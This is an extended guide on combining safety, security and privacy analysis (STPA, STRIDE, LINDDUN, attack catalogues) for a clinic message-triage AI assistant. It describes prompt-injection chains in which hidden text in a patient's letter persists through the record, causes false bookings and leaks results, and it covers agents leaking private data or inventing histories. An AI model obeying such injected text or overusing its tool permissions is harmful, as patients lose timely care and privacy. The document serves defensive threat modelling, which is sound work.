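Many joint analyses use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson of MIT published in the early 2010s. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) illustrates the reasoning behind it with a driverless vehicle that travels at 30 kilometres an hour in an area closed to people. Its designers consider the speed safe, but bad weather makes the road slippery and lengthens the braking distance, so the vehicle can crash even though none of its parts has failed. Methods that examine components one at a time tend to miss such accidents. STPA analysts therefore examine how the system is controlled: who or what gives commands, what information the commands are based on, and when a command would be dangerous.

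They begin with losses and hazards. For the clinics, one loss might be that an urgent patient is not seen in time and comes to harm. The matching hazard is an urgent message that no clinician has read within 30 minutes. Negating the hazard gives the design constraint that a clinician must read every urgent message within 30 minutes.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that puts the controllers with the most authority at the top. Commands run down and feedback runs up. At the clinics, the medical director sets the rules for urgency. Below her are the nurses and the assistant, and below them are the queue and the calendar. The nurses and the assistant can both reorder the queue. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the current situation. A nurse's process model is what she believes about the patients who are waiting. The diagram already shows a weakness,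 because the nurses are supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes but see the messages in the order the assistant has chosen.

The team then looks for circumstances that would make each command unsafe. STPA defines four standard ways this can happen, shown here for the command "move this message to the urgent queue".

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example at the clinics |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A message about chest pain stays in the routine queue |
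| A controller gives it when it should not | Sixty requests for repeat prescriptions enter the urgent queue and bury the real emergencies |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The message moves after the last nurse has gone home |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The message returns to the routine queue before a nurse has read it |

The result is a list of unsafe control actions, each with its controller, the command, what is wrong with the command, the circumstances and the hazard. One of the clinics' entries would be "The assistant does not move a message to the urgent queue when the patient reports urgent symptoms."

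In the last step, the team works out why this might happen and writes the possible causes as loss scenarios. The controller may have a wrong process model or a bad decision rule, or it may lack feedback. A correct command may also never reach its target. Berger describes STPA as a worst-case method, in which analysts ignore existing safeguards because they may fail. So the clinics could not dismiss a scenario just because a person sees every message within four hours.

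STPA-Sec, which Leveson and William Young introduced in 2013, uses the same steps and adds scenarios in which someone causes the unsafe action on purpose. For beginners, Berger prefers a later extension that adds two more kinds of unsafe action: a command whose value is too high or too low, and a command that the receiver does not follow. Analysts using this extension also label each cause as accidental or intentional.

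The following scenario for the clinics involves no attacker. A month ago a woman wrote about chest pain, and her doctor recorded a pulled muscle. Today she writes that the pain is back and has spread to her arm. The assistant reads her record, treats the pain as a known and harmless complaint, and leaves the message in the routine queue. The record is accurate, and the assistant has used it as its designers intended.

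In the scenario with an attacker, the woman's former husband writes to the clinics in her name through a web form that does not check the sender's identity. He says that a hospital has examined her chest pain and found nothing wrong. The clinics file his message in her record. When she develops real symptoms the next day and writes to the clinics, the assistant ranks her message as routine.

Both scenarios depend on the same design flaw: earlier entries in the record can lower the urgency of a new message. Letting earlier entries raise the urgency but never lower it would address both scenarios, though it would cause some false alarms. Checking the sender's identity would stop only the former husband. A team that had looked only for attackers might well have chosen the identity check and left the woman with the accurate record in danger.

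### What a threat model leaves out

Khlaaf objects in principle to relying on a security analysis, because threat modelling looks for ways a system's surroundings could harm it and does not cover harm the system itself causes. If the analysis found no serious threats, the clinics would know that the assistant is hard to attack, but not how often it assesses patients wrongly.

Khlaaf has a similar complaint about scoring. Security teams often rank vulnerabilities with DREAD or the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rate how serious a vulnerability is and how likely it is to matter. Some researchers had proposed rating the harms of AI the same way. She replies that these scores are subjective and apply to individual vulnerabilities, whereas the worst harms may come from the design as a whole.

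She would keep threat modelling, which can uncover attacks that make a model hurt people, but put it inside a wider safety assessment, since a threat can count as one type of hazard. Her argument is strongest against methods that sort threats into fixed security categories. It is weaker against Shostack's open question, "What can go wrong?", because a nurse could answer that a message might be misfiled.

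Safety engineering does not solve the measurement problem either. Engineers can use records of past failures to estimate how often a hardware part will fail, but Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. She leaves estimating likelihood out of her framework. The clinics are better placed to estimate it than the developer of a general-purpose model, because they can test one assistant on one task.

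This is close to Khlaaf's own proposal to define the operating conditions before assessing the risk. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Evidence that a car is safe on a motorway in clear weather does not show that it is safe in a city or in snow. Similarly, she argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, so an assessor should assess uses one at a time.

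She describes the conditions under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem can enter, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. The team fills in every heading for each hazard. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier was trained on images that do not properly represent some groups. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, the entry point is the training data, the characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer.

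The clinics might decide that the assistant is for adults who write about themselves, in either of two languages, while a nurse is on duty. Going through the headings would then show a gap in that description. Khlaaf lists a system's user separately from the person its output is about, and at the clinics these can be different people. For example, a mother might write from her own account about a fever in her six-week-old baby, which needs urgent attention, but the assistant would read the mother's record, which describes a healthy woman of 30.

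Khlaaf wrote her report in March 2023, though a copy posted online in 2026 makes it look newer. She wrote it before many companies let models act through email and calendars, and none of her five headings specifically covers the actions a system may take. She encourages users to add headings, and the clinics should add one for those actions.

Operating conditions protect people only if the system stays within them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a machine-learning component used to detect when a system has left its conditions will also make errors. If the assistant had to work out whether a message was about a baby, it would sometimes be wrong. A compulsory question on the form, "Is this about you or someone else?", would be more reliable, though people can still tick the wrong box. The National Academies also point out that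 many systems encounter new things even within their conditions, such as a disease that did not exist when the model was trained. The list of conditions therefore needs regular revision.

### The case for keeping teams separate

Putting everything into one safety assessment combines safety and security practices that can conflict. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, agree that safety and security teams cannot ignore each other, but they doubt that one process can serve both. Safety engineers value openness and usually assume that the operator means well, while security engineers may need to keep information secret because a detailed safety argument can show an attacker the system's weak points.

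Joint analysis also faces practical obstacles. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams and cannot attend every meeting. Joint brainstorming sessions take a lot of time, and they work only if everyone present is competent in the subject. Suppliers may issue several major security patches in the time it takes to repeat a joint analysis. Johnson and Kelly add that a specialist from one field is unlikely to have the knowledge or authority to judge effects in the other, and may be overconfident in those judgements.

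They call their alternative independent co-assurance. Each team does its own analysis and builds its own case that the system is acceptable, made up of claims and the evidence for them. Both teams follow parallel principles and use a common format so they can link related entries. When the security team changes its entry for a vulnerability, the safety team's entries for the related hazards also change. The teams agree in advance when they will exchange information and what each may see.

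At the clinics, the safety team might use a test on 3,000 past messages to support its claim that the assistant ranks messages correctly. That test assumes that patients wrote the messages themselves. If the security team then records that the web form does not check identity, the safety team can see through the link that part of its evidence no longer holds. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, likewise says that a security problem can defeat a safety argument without simply being a safety problem. It concludes that people can analyse the two together only if they keep the concepts distinct.

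Johnson and Kelly propose the co-assurance framework and describe the results they expect, but they do not report a trial. A more basic limit is that a link passes on a warning only if somebody has already noticed that two entries are related, so separate teams may never discover the most important connections. The framework also covers only two fields. Five kinds of objectives make ten pairs to connect, and the clinics do not have the staff for ten sets of regular meetings.

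### What studies have found

STPA came from fields such as aviation, so it was uncertain whether it would work for AI. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three cases: a Dutch system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. Its steps needed few changes. For the sepsis system, one list of losses included the death of an infant, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of privacy. This supports the idea that one analysis can start from several kinds of objectives.

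The control diagrams also raised the question, important to the clinics, of how much the system controls doctors. Doctors stay in control of the decision if a hospital only offers them the sepsis warning, but the system partly controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The unsafe actions the researchers found included equipment faults, poor design choices and communication failures between teams. A communication failure might mean, for example, that the developers of an image model receive the wrong safety requirements.

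Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis takes time and expertise and that the analysts' values affect the result. For the image tools alone, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The researchers did not analyse the same systems with another method, so the study shows that STPA is usable but not that it finds more than other methods.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, considers a system much like the clinic assistant. The system is an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason.

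Doshi and colleagues used an adapted STPA to work from what each person values to what they could lose, and then to requirements. One requirement was that emails must leave out private information unless the user explicitly allows it. They turned this into a rule, enforceable by software outside the agent, that no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. A second rule makes the agent notify everyone invited whenever it changes an event. They tested the rules in a mathematical model by searching every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings when the rules were applied. However, they tested a model of an agent rather than a real one, and the guarantee depends on correct labels for which data are private.

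For attacks, the most informative study is a war game at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026). In the imagined scenario, a group of drones guards a military base, and an AI agent allows one person to supervise them all. A defending team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections. An attacking team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version to plan attacks.

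The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one successful attack, the attackers created ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real threat. This worked because the drones were designed to investigate anything ambiguous automatically, and the defenders had no protection against it. Disguising the attackers as friendly troops failed because the defenders had planned to identify their own people with visual tags. The researchers concluded that only a practical test could settle whether another attack, which used printed patterns to fool the drones' cameras, would work.

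Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. The defenders anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, but a team that misses more than half still needs other sources of ideas. The two sides agreed much more closely on the early steps. They listed the same four losses, in a different order, and most of the same hazards, although the defenders missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. Because both sides used versions of STPA-Sec, we cannot tell from the game how defenders would have done with an ordinary threat model.

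A thorough analysis can require a lot of human review. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried a modified STPA on a simple app that recommends walking trails, with a language model doing much of the work. They listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 and designed controls for three of those. The model found the hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but people still had to judge which ones mattered. At one minute each, reading all 1,159 would take more than 19 hours.

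STPA has no built-in way to choose among so many results. Berger describes one remedy, in which the team scores each unsafe action from 1 to 5 for severity, for how little time there is to respond, and for how little the analysts know about it. The team multiplies the three scores and drops the actions with the lowest products before looking for scenarios. In her experience, this shifts the work to scoring rather than reducing it, but the scores later help designers decide what to fix.

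Different steps of the analysis also need people with different expertise. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, built a tool that applies STPA-Sec to medical devices that use AI, and tried it on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. They found that manufacturers can analyse losses, hazards and control actions using their medical and device knowledge, but many lack the security expertise to work out how an attacker could cause an unsafe action. The tool fills part of this gap by searching a public database of known vulnerabilities and writing attack scenarios, each in about three minutes or less. On average, though, more than a third of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were irrelevant, and a language model judged the scenarios' accuracy, reported as 95.3 per cent. The tool also covers only attacks that feed false data to a device.

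Few studies directly compare joint and separate analysis. None of these studies gave a joint team and separate teams the same system and the same number of hours, then counted what each missed. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of methods that combine safety and security in formal models, found no large case studies and no analysis of trade-offs between the two.

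Two weaker pieces of evidence point in different directions. In *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues combined STPA with security analysis and studies of how people do their work, and applied the result to an example specification from British defence. They found security controls that would add to operators' workload at time-critical moments, and reported that a security analysis alone would have missed some of the problems. They judged the result themselves and did not compare it with an existing set of requirements. Johnson and Kelly, however, cite a 2016 study of a real automotive system in which STPA-Sec worked best during early design but could not meet all the safety and security needs on its own.

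The difference between joint and linked analyses is also smaller in practice than in theory. Thron and colleagues assumed that a security analyst and a safety analyst would have separate roles but contribute to one shared model. Their full risk diagram was too complicated to print legibly.

### How to choose

Without good comparisons, the choice has to rest on the system and on the people available to analyse it.

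| Circumstance | Arrangement it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do little harm unless someone attacks it | Extended security analysis | The other arrangements would cost more and find little extra |
| The same few actions affect several objectives | Joint | One model shows all the effects of an action |
| The design is still open to change | Joint | The team can remove a shared flaw cheaply |
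| Experienced teams already exist for each field | Linked | Each team can work in depth with familiar methods |
| The software or the attacks change every few weeks | Linked | One team can update its part without restarting the rest |
| Only a few people may see details of attacks | Linked | The teams can limit what they exchange |

An extended security analysis would not be enough for the clinics, because the assistant can injure a patient even when nobody attacks it. The assistant has only a few commands, and most of them affect several objectives, which favors one joint analysis. But the supplier will change the model that the clinics rent, and few of the owners know much about attacks, which are reasons to use several linked analyses instead.

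The clinics should do the early steps jointly and then divide the work. All seven owners can agree on the losses, the hazards, the operating conditions and the control diagram in two half-day workshops, which would take seven person-days in total. The head of IT security should take part from the start, because the defenders in the war game missed a hazard that the attackers saw. After the workshops, the medical director and the nurses can look for scenarios without an attacker while the security staff look for scenarios with one. Both groups should work from the same list of unsafe control actions, so that an identity check and a rule about old records appear side by side as answers to the same problem.

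The two groups need to meet when either finds a scenario that affects someone else's objective, and again before anyone builds or buys a measure. If the supplier changes the model, each group can recheck its own scenarios and report any changes. If the assistant gains a new ability, such as sending replies without staff involvement, the diagram gains a new command and all seven owners should repeat the joint steps.

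## Finding what can go wrong for each objective

Before looking for scenarios, the security staff and the nurses both need to know where a sentence in a patient's letter ends up. The control diagram from the joint workshops shows who can command what at the clinics, but not where data goes, so the analyst draws a single data-flow diagram. Both groups then go through it with catalogues of known kinds of threat.

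### Drawing the clinic assistant

Data-flow diagrams use four symbols. An external entity is a person or system outside the analyst's control, such as a patient. A process does something with data, a data store keeps it, and an arrow shows it moving. Threat analysts add trust boundaries, usually dashed red lines, between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. Data that crosses a boundary may need checking before anything relies on it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labelling each arrow with the data type and protocol. It also recommends setting aside at least two hours for a session, because people usually spend the first hour agreeing on how the system works.

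In the diagram of an AI system, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* also includes how the prompt is built, what the system remembers, which tools it can call, what outside data it takes in and where a person must approve something. The clinics' diagram has ten flows.

| Flow | From | To | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient | Web form | Message and attachment | Internet to clinics |
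| 2 | Web form | Patient record | A copy of both, filed under the name given | None |
| 3 | Web form | Prompt assembly | Message and attachment | Patient's text to clinics' instructions |
| 4 | Patient record | Prompt assembly | Medical history and earlier messages | Stored text to clinics' instructions |
| 5 | Queue and calendar | Prompt assembly | Waiting messages and free appointments | None |
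| 6 | Prompt assembly | Supplier's model | The complete prompt | Clinics to supplier |
| 7 | Supplier's model | Tool program | Requests to look up, reorder or book | Supplier to clinics |
| 8 | Tool program | Record, queue and calendar | Lookups and changes | Request to real action |
| 9 | Supplier's model | Staff screen | Draft reply | Supplier to clinics |
| 10 | Staff | Patient | Reply, once a person presses send | Clinics to internet |

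Prompt assembly is the program that combines the clinics' instructions, the message, the attachment, the record and the calendar into one text for the model. Microsoft treats this step as a separate security boundary because assumptions about what to trust build up there unnoticed. The program can mark where the patient's letter begins and ends, but the model still reads the text inside and outside the marks, so the boundary at flow 3 is weak. The analyst should still draw it, because the hidden instruction enters there.

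The assistant has no separate memory, but the patient record serves as one. The clinics file each message in the record, and the assistant reads the record the next time the patient writes. Flows 2 and 4 therefore form a loop, so a sentence someone writes today can affect a ranking next month. An analyst working only from the design documents might leave out flow 2, because staff think of filing as paperwork.

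### Security threats with STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE in 1999, and Microsoft adopted it three years later. The name is an acronym for six kinds of security threat, each breaking a different security property.

| Kind | Meaning | Property it breaks | Example at the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication | Someone writes in another patient's name (flow 1) |
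| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | An employee alters a stored message (flow 4) |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | A nurse denies having sent a reply (flow 10) |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who may not see it | Confidentiality | An outsider intercepts prompts on their way to the supplier (flow 6) |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability | Thousands of long attachments stall the queue (flow 3) |
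| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorisation | Text in a letter exploits the assistant's right to open records (flows 3, 7 and 8) |

The analyst considers which of the six threats could happen at each part of the diagram. The parts also affect each other. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* points out that if any component is open to spoofing, nobody can claim that the system properly authenticates all its users.

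The clinics' second objective allows the assistant to open only the sender's record. Suppose the tool program enforces this limit at flow 8 by comparing the requested record with the name on the form. Because the form doesn't check that name, a stranger could type in a patient's name, and the tool program would let the assistant open her record. If a nurse then sent the reply to the address the stranger gave, he would have her results. Tests of the tool program wouldn't reveal this problem, because the program would be comparing the names correctly.

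Microsoft considers STRIDE useful for beginners but no substitute for thinking like an attacker. Its guide recommends writing down the assumptions behind a design, such as that every logged-in user means well, and working out what would happen if they were false. The clinics, for example, probably assume that a letter on hospital paper comes from a hospital.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) argues that STRIDE does not capture attacks on AI agents, and adds a seventh category that includes prompt injection, planting false context and tricking an agent into unsafe use of its tools. Injected text fits under elevation of privilege in the table above, so the extra category isn't strictly necessary. But it could help a beginner, who may not realise that an attacker can use a letter to exploit the assistant's permissions. Bandara and colleagues also built software that identifies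 threats from a diagram. They trained its image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples, which is weak preparation for the diagrams that real teams draw.

### Lists of attacks on AI

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) matches two public lists that give more detail about attacks on AI to each other. One is ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, which describes what attackers do. The version used in the paper contained 58 techniques, six of them specific to language models, grouped under 14 tactics, which are intermediate aims such as scouting a system or getting data out of it.

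OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. It chooses them based on their consequences, how easy they are to exploit and how often they occur. The edition that Jedrzejewski and colleagues used listed prompt injection, insecure output handling, training data poisoning, model denial of service, supply chain vulnerabilities, sensitive information disclosure, insecure plugin design, excessive agency, overreliance and model theft. Both lists change, so an analyst should check for the current editions.

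In ATLAS, prompt injection serves four tactics: getting into a system, staying there (persistence), evading its defences and gaining privileges. The clinics could easily overlook the threat of persistence. They file each letter in the patient's record, so the model reads a hidden instruction again whenever that patient writes, even if the new letter is about something else and the original message has been deleted from the queue.

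The tool that reorders the queue has what OWASP calls "excessive agency": it can move any message, although the assistant only needs to place the one it is reading. An injected instruction could therefore move other patients' messages down the queue without making a false booking.

### Privacy threats with LINDDUN

LINDDUN, developed at KU Leuven, categorizes privacy threats as STRIDE categorizes security threats. According to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think mainly of two of LINDDUN's seven kinds of threat, data disclosure and non-compliance.

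| Kind | Meaning | Example at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions to learn more about a person or group | The supplier connects one patient's messages over several months (flow 6) |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | A rare disease gives away the author of a message with no name on it (flow 6) |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to tie a person to a claim or action | A stored message proves that a teenager asked about contraception (flow 2) |
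| Detecting | Deducing from observation that someone is involved | The form reveals who is a patient (flow 1) |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, using or sharing too much personal data | The model receives a whole record to handle a repeat prescription (flow 4) |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Telling people too little about the use of their data, or giving them too little control | Patients don't know that software ranks their messages (flow 3) |
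| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The clinics keep messages longer than the law allows (flow 2) |

Non-repudiation is a threat in LINDDUN but a protection in STRIDE, a disagreement that affects how the clinics keep records.

NIST's *Question 2*, part of a worked example about genetic data, shows how to apply the seven kinds to one flow at a time. In the first flow, a clerk hands a biological sample to a laboratory technician. NIST keeps only linking, because a technician known to work on one disease connects the donor to that disease. It gives a reason for dismissing each of the other six. For example, it dismisses detecting as unavoidable because the sample has to be identifiable at this stage. Recording these reasons takes time, but it lets a later analyst reopen a decision when the facts change.

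Detecting is the kind of threat people are most likely to miss at flow 1 of the clinics' diagram. Suppose the form replies "We could not find this patient" whenever a name and date of birth don't match a record. A man could then enter his former wife's details to find out whether she is registered. If one of the clinics treats only addiction, he would learn something about her health without anyone opening her record.

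### Extending LINDDUN to generative AI

KU Leuven researchers and colleagues from Huawei have since adapted LINDDUN to generative AI. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) draws on research papers and a practical case. It gives the number of papers as 65 in its account of the method but 58 in its introduction. Most came from leading conferences on security, privacy and machine learning. The largest group, 45 per cent, dealt with models that leak data to their users. Only 13 per cent dealt with agents that leak data to outside systems, tools or other agents, a risk that matters more for the clinics.

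The practical case was a chatbot that answers employees' questions, such as how much holiday they have left. Three researchers applied ordinary LINDDUN to it, flow by flow, and found 127 privacy threats, which two industry practitioners reviewed. When a threat from the papers or the chatbot didn't fit LINDDUN well, the group discussed whether to extend the catalogue.

They changed three of the seven kinds:

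- Data disclosure gained two entries. One covers a model's internal data, from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text. The other covers fabrication, in which a model invents personal data and someone treats it as true.
- Unawareness and unintervenability gained five. Four concern the difficulty of seeing, correcting or erasing personal data that a model has learned or invented. The fifth covers interference with personal decisions, as when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear and steers them towards something drastic.
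- Non-compliance gained entries for the EU's AI Act and for AI standards.

To test the result, they analysed a more complex system, a group of AI agents that book travel, order food and write messages on a user's behalf. They found 98 threats and added 36 examples about agents, but the catalogue needed no further entries. The finished version has 100 new examples in total.

Only nine of the 98 threats depended on the new entries. Liao and colleagues reasonably take this as support for extending an established catalogue rather than starting again. But people using the old version might not have found the other 89, since the new examples may have helped the team recognise them, and nobody analysed the agents with the old version for comparison. The team also left out parts of the system that were unrelated to generative AI or resembled the chatbot, so the nine per cent share might not hold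 for a whole system.

Fabrication is the most useful addition for the clinics. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply that mentions a patient's "earlier panic attacks", which she never had. A busy nurse sends it, and the clinics file a copy in the patient's record. When the patient writes about a racing heart a month later, the assistant reads the invented history and ranks her message as routine, so the privacy threat could lead to an injury.

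### Prompts for accidents

The nurses' group needs prompts that don't assume an attacker. Microsoft lists three common patterns: people overestimate a system's intelligence, use it in ways it wasn't designed for, or rely on it when it is wrong. The nurses should add that the assistant performs worse in some languages and dialects. These prompts are most useful where a data flow ends with a person, because attack catalogues contain little about what people do with an answer.

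Overreliance is likely at flow 9, where staff read the drafts. The clinics can measure it by planting an obvious mistake in 50 drafts a month, blocking those drafts from going out, and counting how many the staff try to send.

Unintended use is harder to predict, so the analyst should watch people at work. Receptionists might start using the urgency ranking to decide whose phone calls to return first. The ranking covers only written messages, so callers who never write would be called back last.

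To find poor performance in some groups, the clinics need separate results for each group. Suppose one in 20 urgent messages, or two a day, is in the clinics' second language. If the assistant missed a tenth of these and none of the others, its overall failure rate would be only 0.5 per cent, but a patient who wrote an urgent message in that language would face a one-in-ten risk of having it missed. To test the group against their threshold of 999 in 1,000, the clinics would need about 3,000 urgent messages in that language, which would take more than four years to collect at two a day. Speakers of the language would therefore have to write realistic test messages. Until then, the clinics would depend on their rule that a person sees every message within four hours.

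### Cards, automated analysis and a user test

PLOT4ai, a deck of cards by Isabel Barberá, is broader than STRIDE or LINDDUN. It covers data governance, cybersecurity, safety and environmental harm. Liao and colleagues count 138 cards, while *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 86 threats, perhaps because they looked at different versions. A nurse can respond to a card without training in security. But the deck doesn't tie threats to particular parts of a system, so a team can agree that a card applies without working out where. OWASP's *Threat generation* describes a partial remedy, a free drawing tool that lets users attach threats to elements of a diagram and offers threat types from STRIDE, LINDDUN and PLOT4ai.

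PriMod4AI covers only privacy, but it works through every flow automatically. For each flow, the software searches LINDDUN and a collection of attacks on AI models, picks the seven most relevant passages, and gives them to a language model with a description of the flow. The model returns a list of threats with reasons. The collection includes attacks that LINDDUN lacks, such as finding out whether a person's data was used to train a model.

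Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI on a face recognition login with seven flows and a self-driving car with 14. They compared it with PILLAR, an older program that automates ordinary LINDDUN. PriMod4AI reproduced between 77.5 and 85.2 per cent of the pairs of flow and threat type that PILLAR found, depending on the system and the language model.

The evaluation had no expert answers for the newer attacks, so it measured how often two language models agreed. They agreed on 78 per cent of threats for the login and 72 per cent for the car. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because both models drew on the same collections and could make the same mistakes. The matching rule was also loose. It treated two threats as the same if their names shared more than a fifth of their distinct words, so "inversion attack" and "poisoning attack" would match.

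For the login, the reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, is 0.75. But kappa cannot exceed about 0.58 for a single list of yes-or-no judgements with 78 per cent agreement, so the published figure may be an average over several lists, or a mistake. Either way, the clinics could use such a program to produce a first draft, which people would then have to check.

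A third approach starts from assets. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool in which the user draws the system with symbols for AI assets such as training data or a model. The tool then looks up known threats to each asset in ATLAS and two other public collections, and the user decides which apply.

Their user test used a real platform for sharing clinical data. Four experts first analysed it by hand and listed 44 threats. Seven people without security training then watched a video and analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. These four were two data scientists, a person with a degree in software and a pharmacist with little knowledge of AI. Scores for ease of use ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100.

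The pharmacist's success is encouraging, but the task was easier than an ordinary analysis. The tool's list of 96 threats already contained all 44 of the experts' threats, so participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them. Nobody did the task without the tool for comparison, and the study does not report how many irrelevant threats participants kept.

A second trial of ThreatFinderAI, at a law firm, shows the risk of narrowing the search too early. The firm wanted to use a language model to draft objection letters. It chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main goal and gave less weight to errors in the letters, because an adviser would check each one. But advisers who rely too much on the model may miss errors. With these priorities, the tool showed only four of the ten assets it had found. If the clinics set the same filter, they could overlook the threat of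 the assistant misranking urgent messages.

### Linking findings into chains

A single finding rarely shows how anyone gets hurt. An injected instruction causes no injury by itself, and neither does a full calendar on a quiet day. The analyst therefore links findings into chains, each leading from an initial event to one or more losses.

In NIST's genetics example, the analysts first used LINDDUN to list possible threats to each flow. They then used PANOPTIC, MITRE's catalogue of privacy attacks, to imagine attacks across the whole system. In one, a laboratory worker compares samples with the studies that will use them and infers a donor's illness. The analysts kept an attack only if the flow-by-flow findings supported it and it damaged at least one of three privacy objectives. The first condition excludes attacks that nothing in the diagram makes possible. All the attacks in the core example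 passed, so it doesn't show how well the check weeds out unrealistic ones.

For each threat, Microsoft recommends recording who acts, what must already be true, what they do and what follows. In the clinics' main chain, the hidden instruction in the letter enters the prompt and causes false bookings, which delay care. Each step depends on a condition that the clinics can change. These conditions are that prompt assembly passes on text people can't see, the calendar accepts more than one booking per message, and no appointments are reserved for emergencies.

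The table tags five chains with the numbers of the objectives they affect in the clinics' register.

| Chain | What happens | Objectives affected |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hidden text leads to false bookings and delayed care, and puts another patient's results in the reply | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| B | The assistant obeys an out-of-date letter and gives away an appointment that an urgent patient needs | 1 |
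| C | An impostor's message enters a patient's record, and her real symptoms later rank as routine | 1, 4 |
| D | The assistant invents a medical history, which later lowers a patient's urgency | 1 |
| E | The form reveals that someone is registered at a clinic | None yet |

Chain A affects objectives with four different owners. If each owner recorded it separately, the register would list it as four threats. Suppose the clinics expect one such letter a year. Anyone who added up the entries would expect four, and might spend money on prompt injection that should go to a more common problem. The chain should therefore have one entry, with one estimate of how often it starts and a separate description of the harm to each objective, because the harms to different people are distinct.

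Chains A and B both end with an urgent patient who can't get an appointment, but they need separate entries because they have different causes, which occur at different rates. A cross-reference to the step they share shows that reserving emergency appointments would help with both. Filtering out invisible text would stop only chain A. Limiting each message to one booking would not stop chain B either, because the out-of-date letter contains only one booking request.

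Chain E has no tag because the second objective covers the contents of records but not the fact that someone has a record. The clinics should widen that objective rather than discard the finding.

### What the catalogues miss

An objective with no findings is the easiest warning sign to spot. Once the chains have tags, the analyst can list all eight objectives and look for any with few or none. STRIDE and LINDDUN would probably produce few findings for the fifth objective, fair access for people who phone, because those people don't appear in the diagram. Catalogues applied flow by flow are also poor at finding actions that never happen, such as when nobody moves an urgent message. STPA covers these directly.

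A catalogue also reflects its makers' purpose. The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, found drawbacks in using LINDDUN for the assessments that European law requires. It created a variant, LIINE4DU, with different categories that focus on people's rights and freedoms.

Social expectations are harder to list. Many privacy researchers judge whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it, an idea called contextual integrity. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people may struggle to identify the relevant settings and norms in advance for AI agents, which may work across many settings at once. At the clinics, a mother might mention her own depression when booking her son's vaccination. If the assistant copies this into the appointment note, her son's school nurse may read it at the vaccination session. Every step could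 be authorised, so a team reviewing the steps might approve them all.

The analyst can look for such cases by showing patients a few real flows with the names removed and asking who they would expect to see the information. If the actual recipients surprise them, that is a sign that the diagram is missing a norm. Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* also says that agents need to understand and respect norms that depend on context, and it describes how to achieve this as an open research problem.

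A rough calculation can indicate how much a search has missed. Two people analyse the same flows without talking to each other. If they find a and b threats, with m in common, an estimate of the total is

a × b / m.

Two analysts can estimate how many threats they have both missed with the formula biologists use to estimate animal populations. If one analyst finds 30 threats, the other finds 20 and they share 12, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together they have found 38, so about 12 are missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all threats are equally easy to find. Analysts who use the same catalogue tend to find and miss the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. One analyst should therefore work from STRIDE and the other from the attack lists or from no list.

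After launch, the analyst can also check complaints and near misses, looking for a chain in the register that matches each one. If a patient complains that her employer learned of her appointment from a calendar invitation, and no chain includes calendar invitations, the diagram is probably missing a flow.

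## Rating one threat against several objectives

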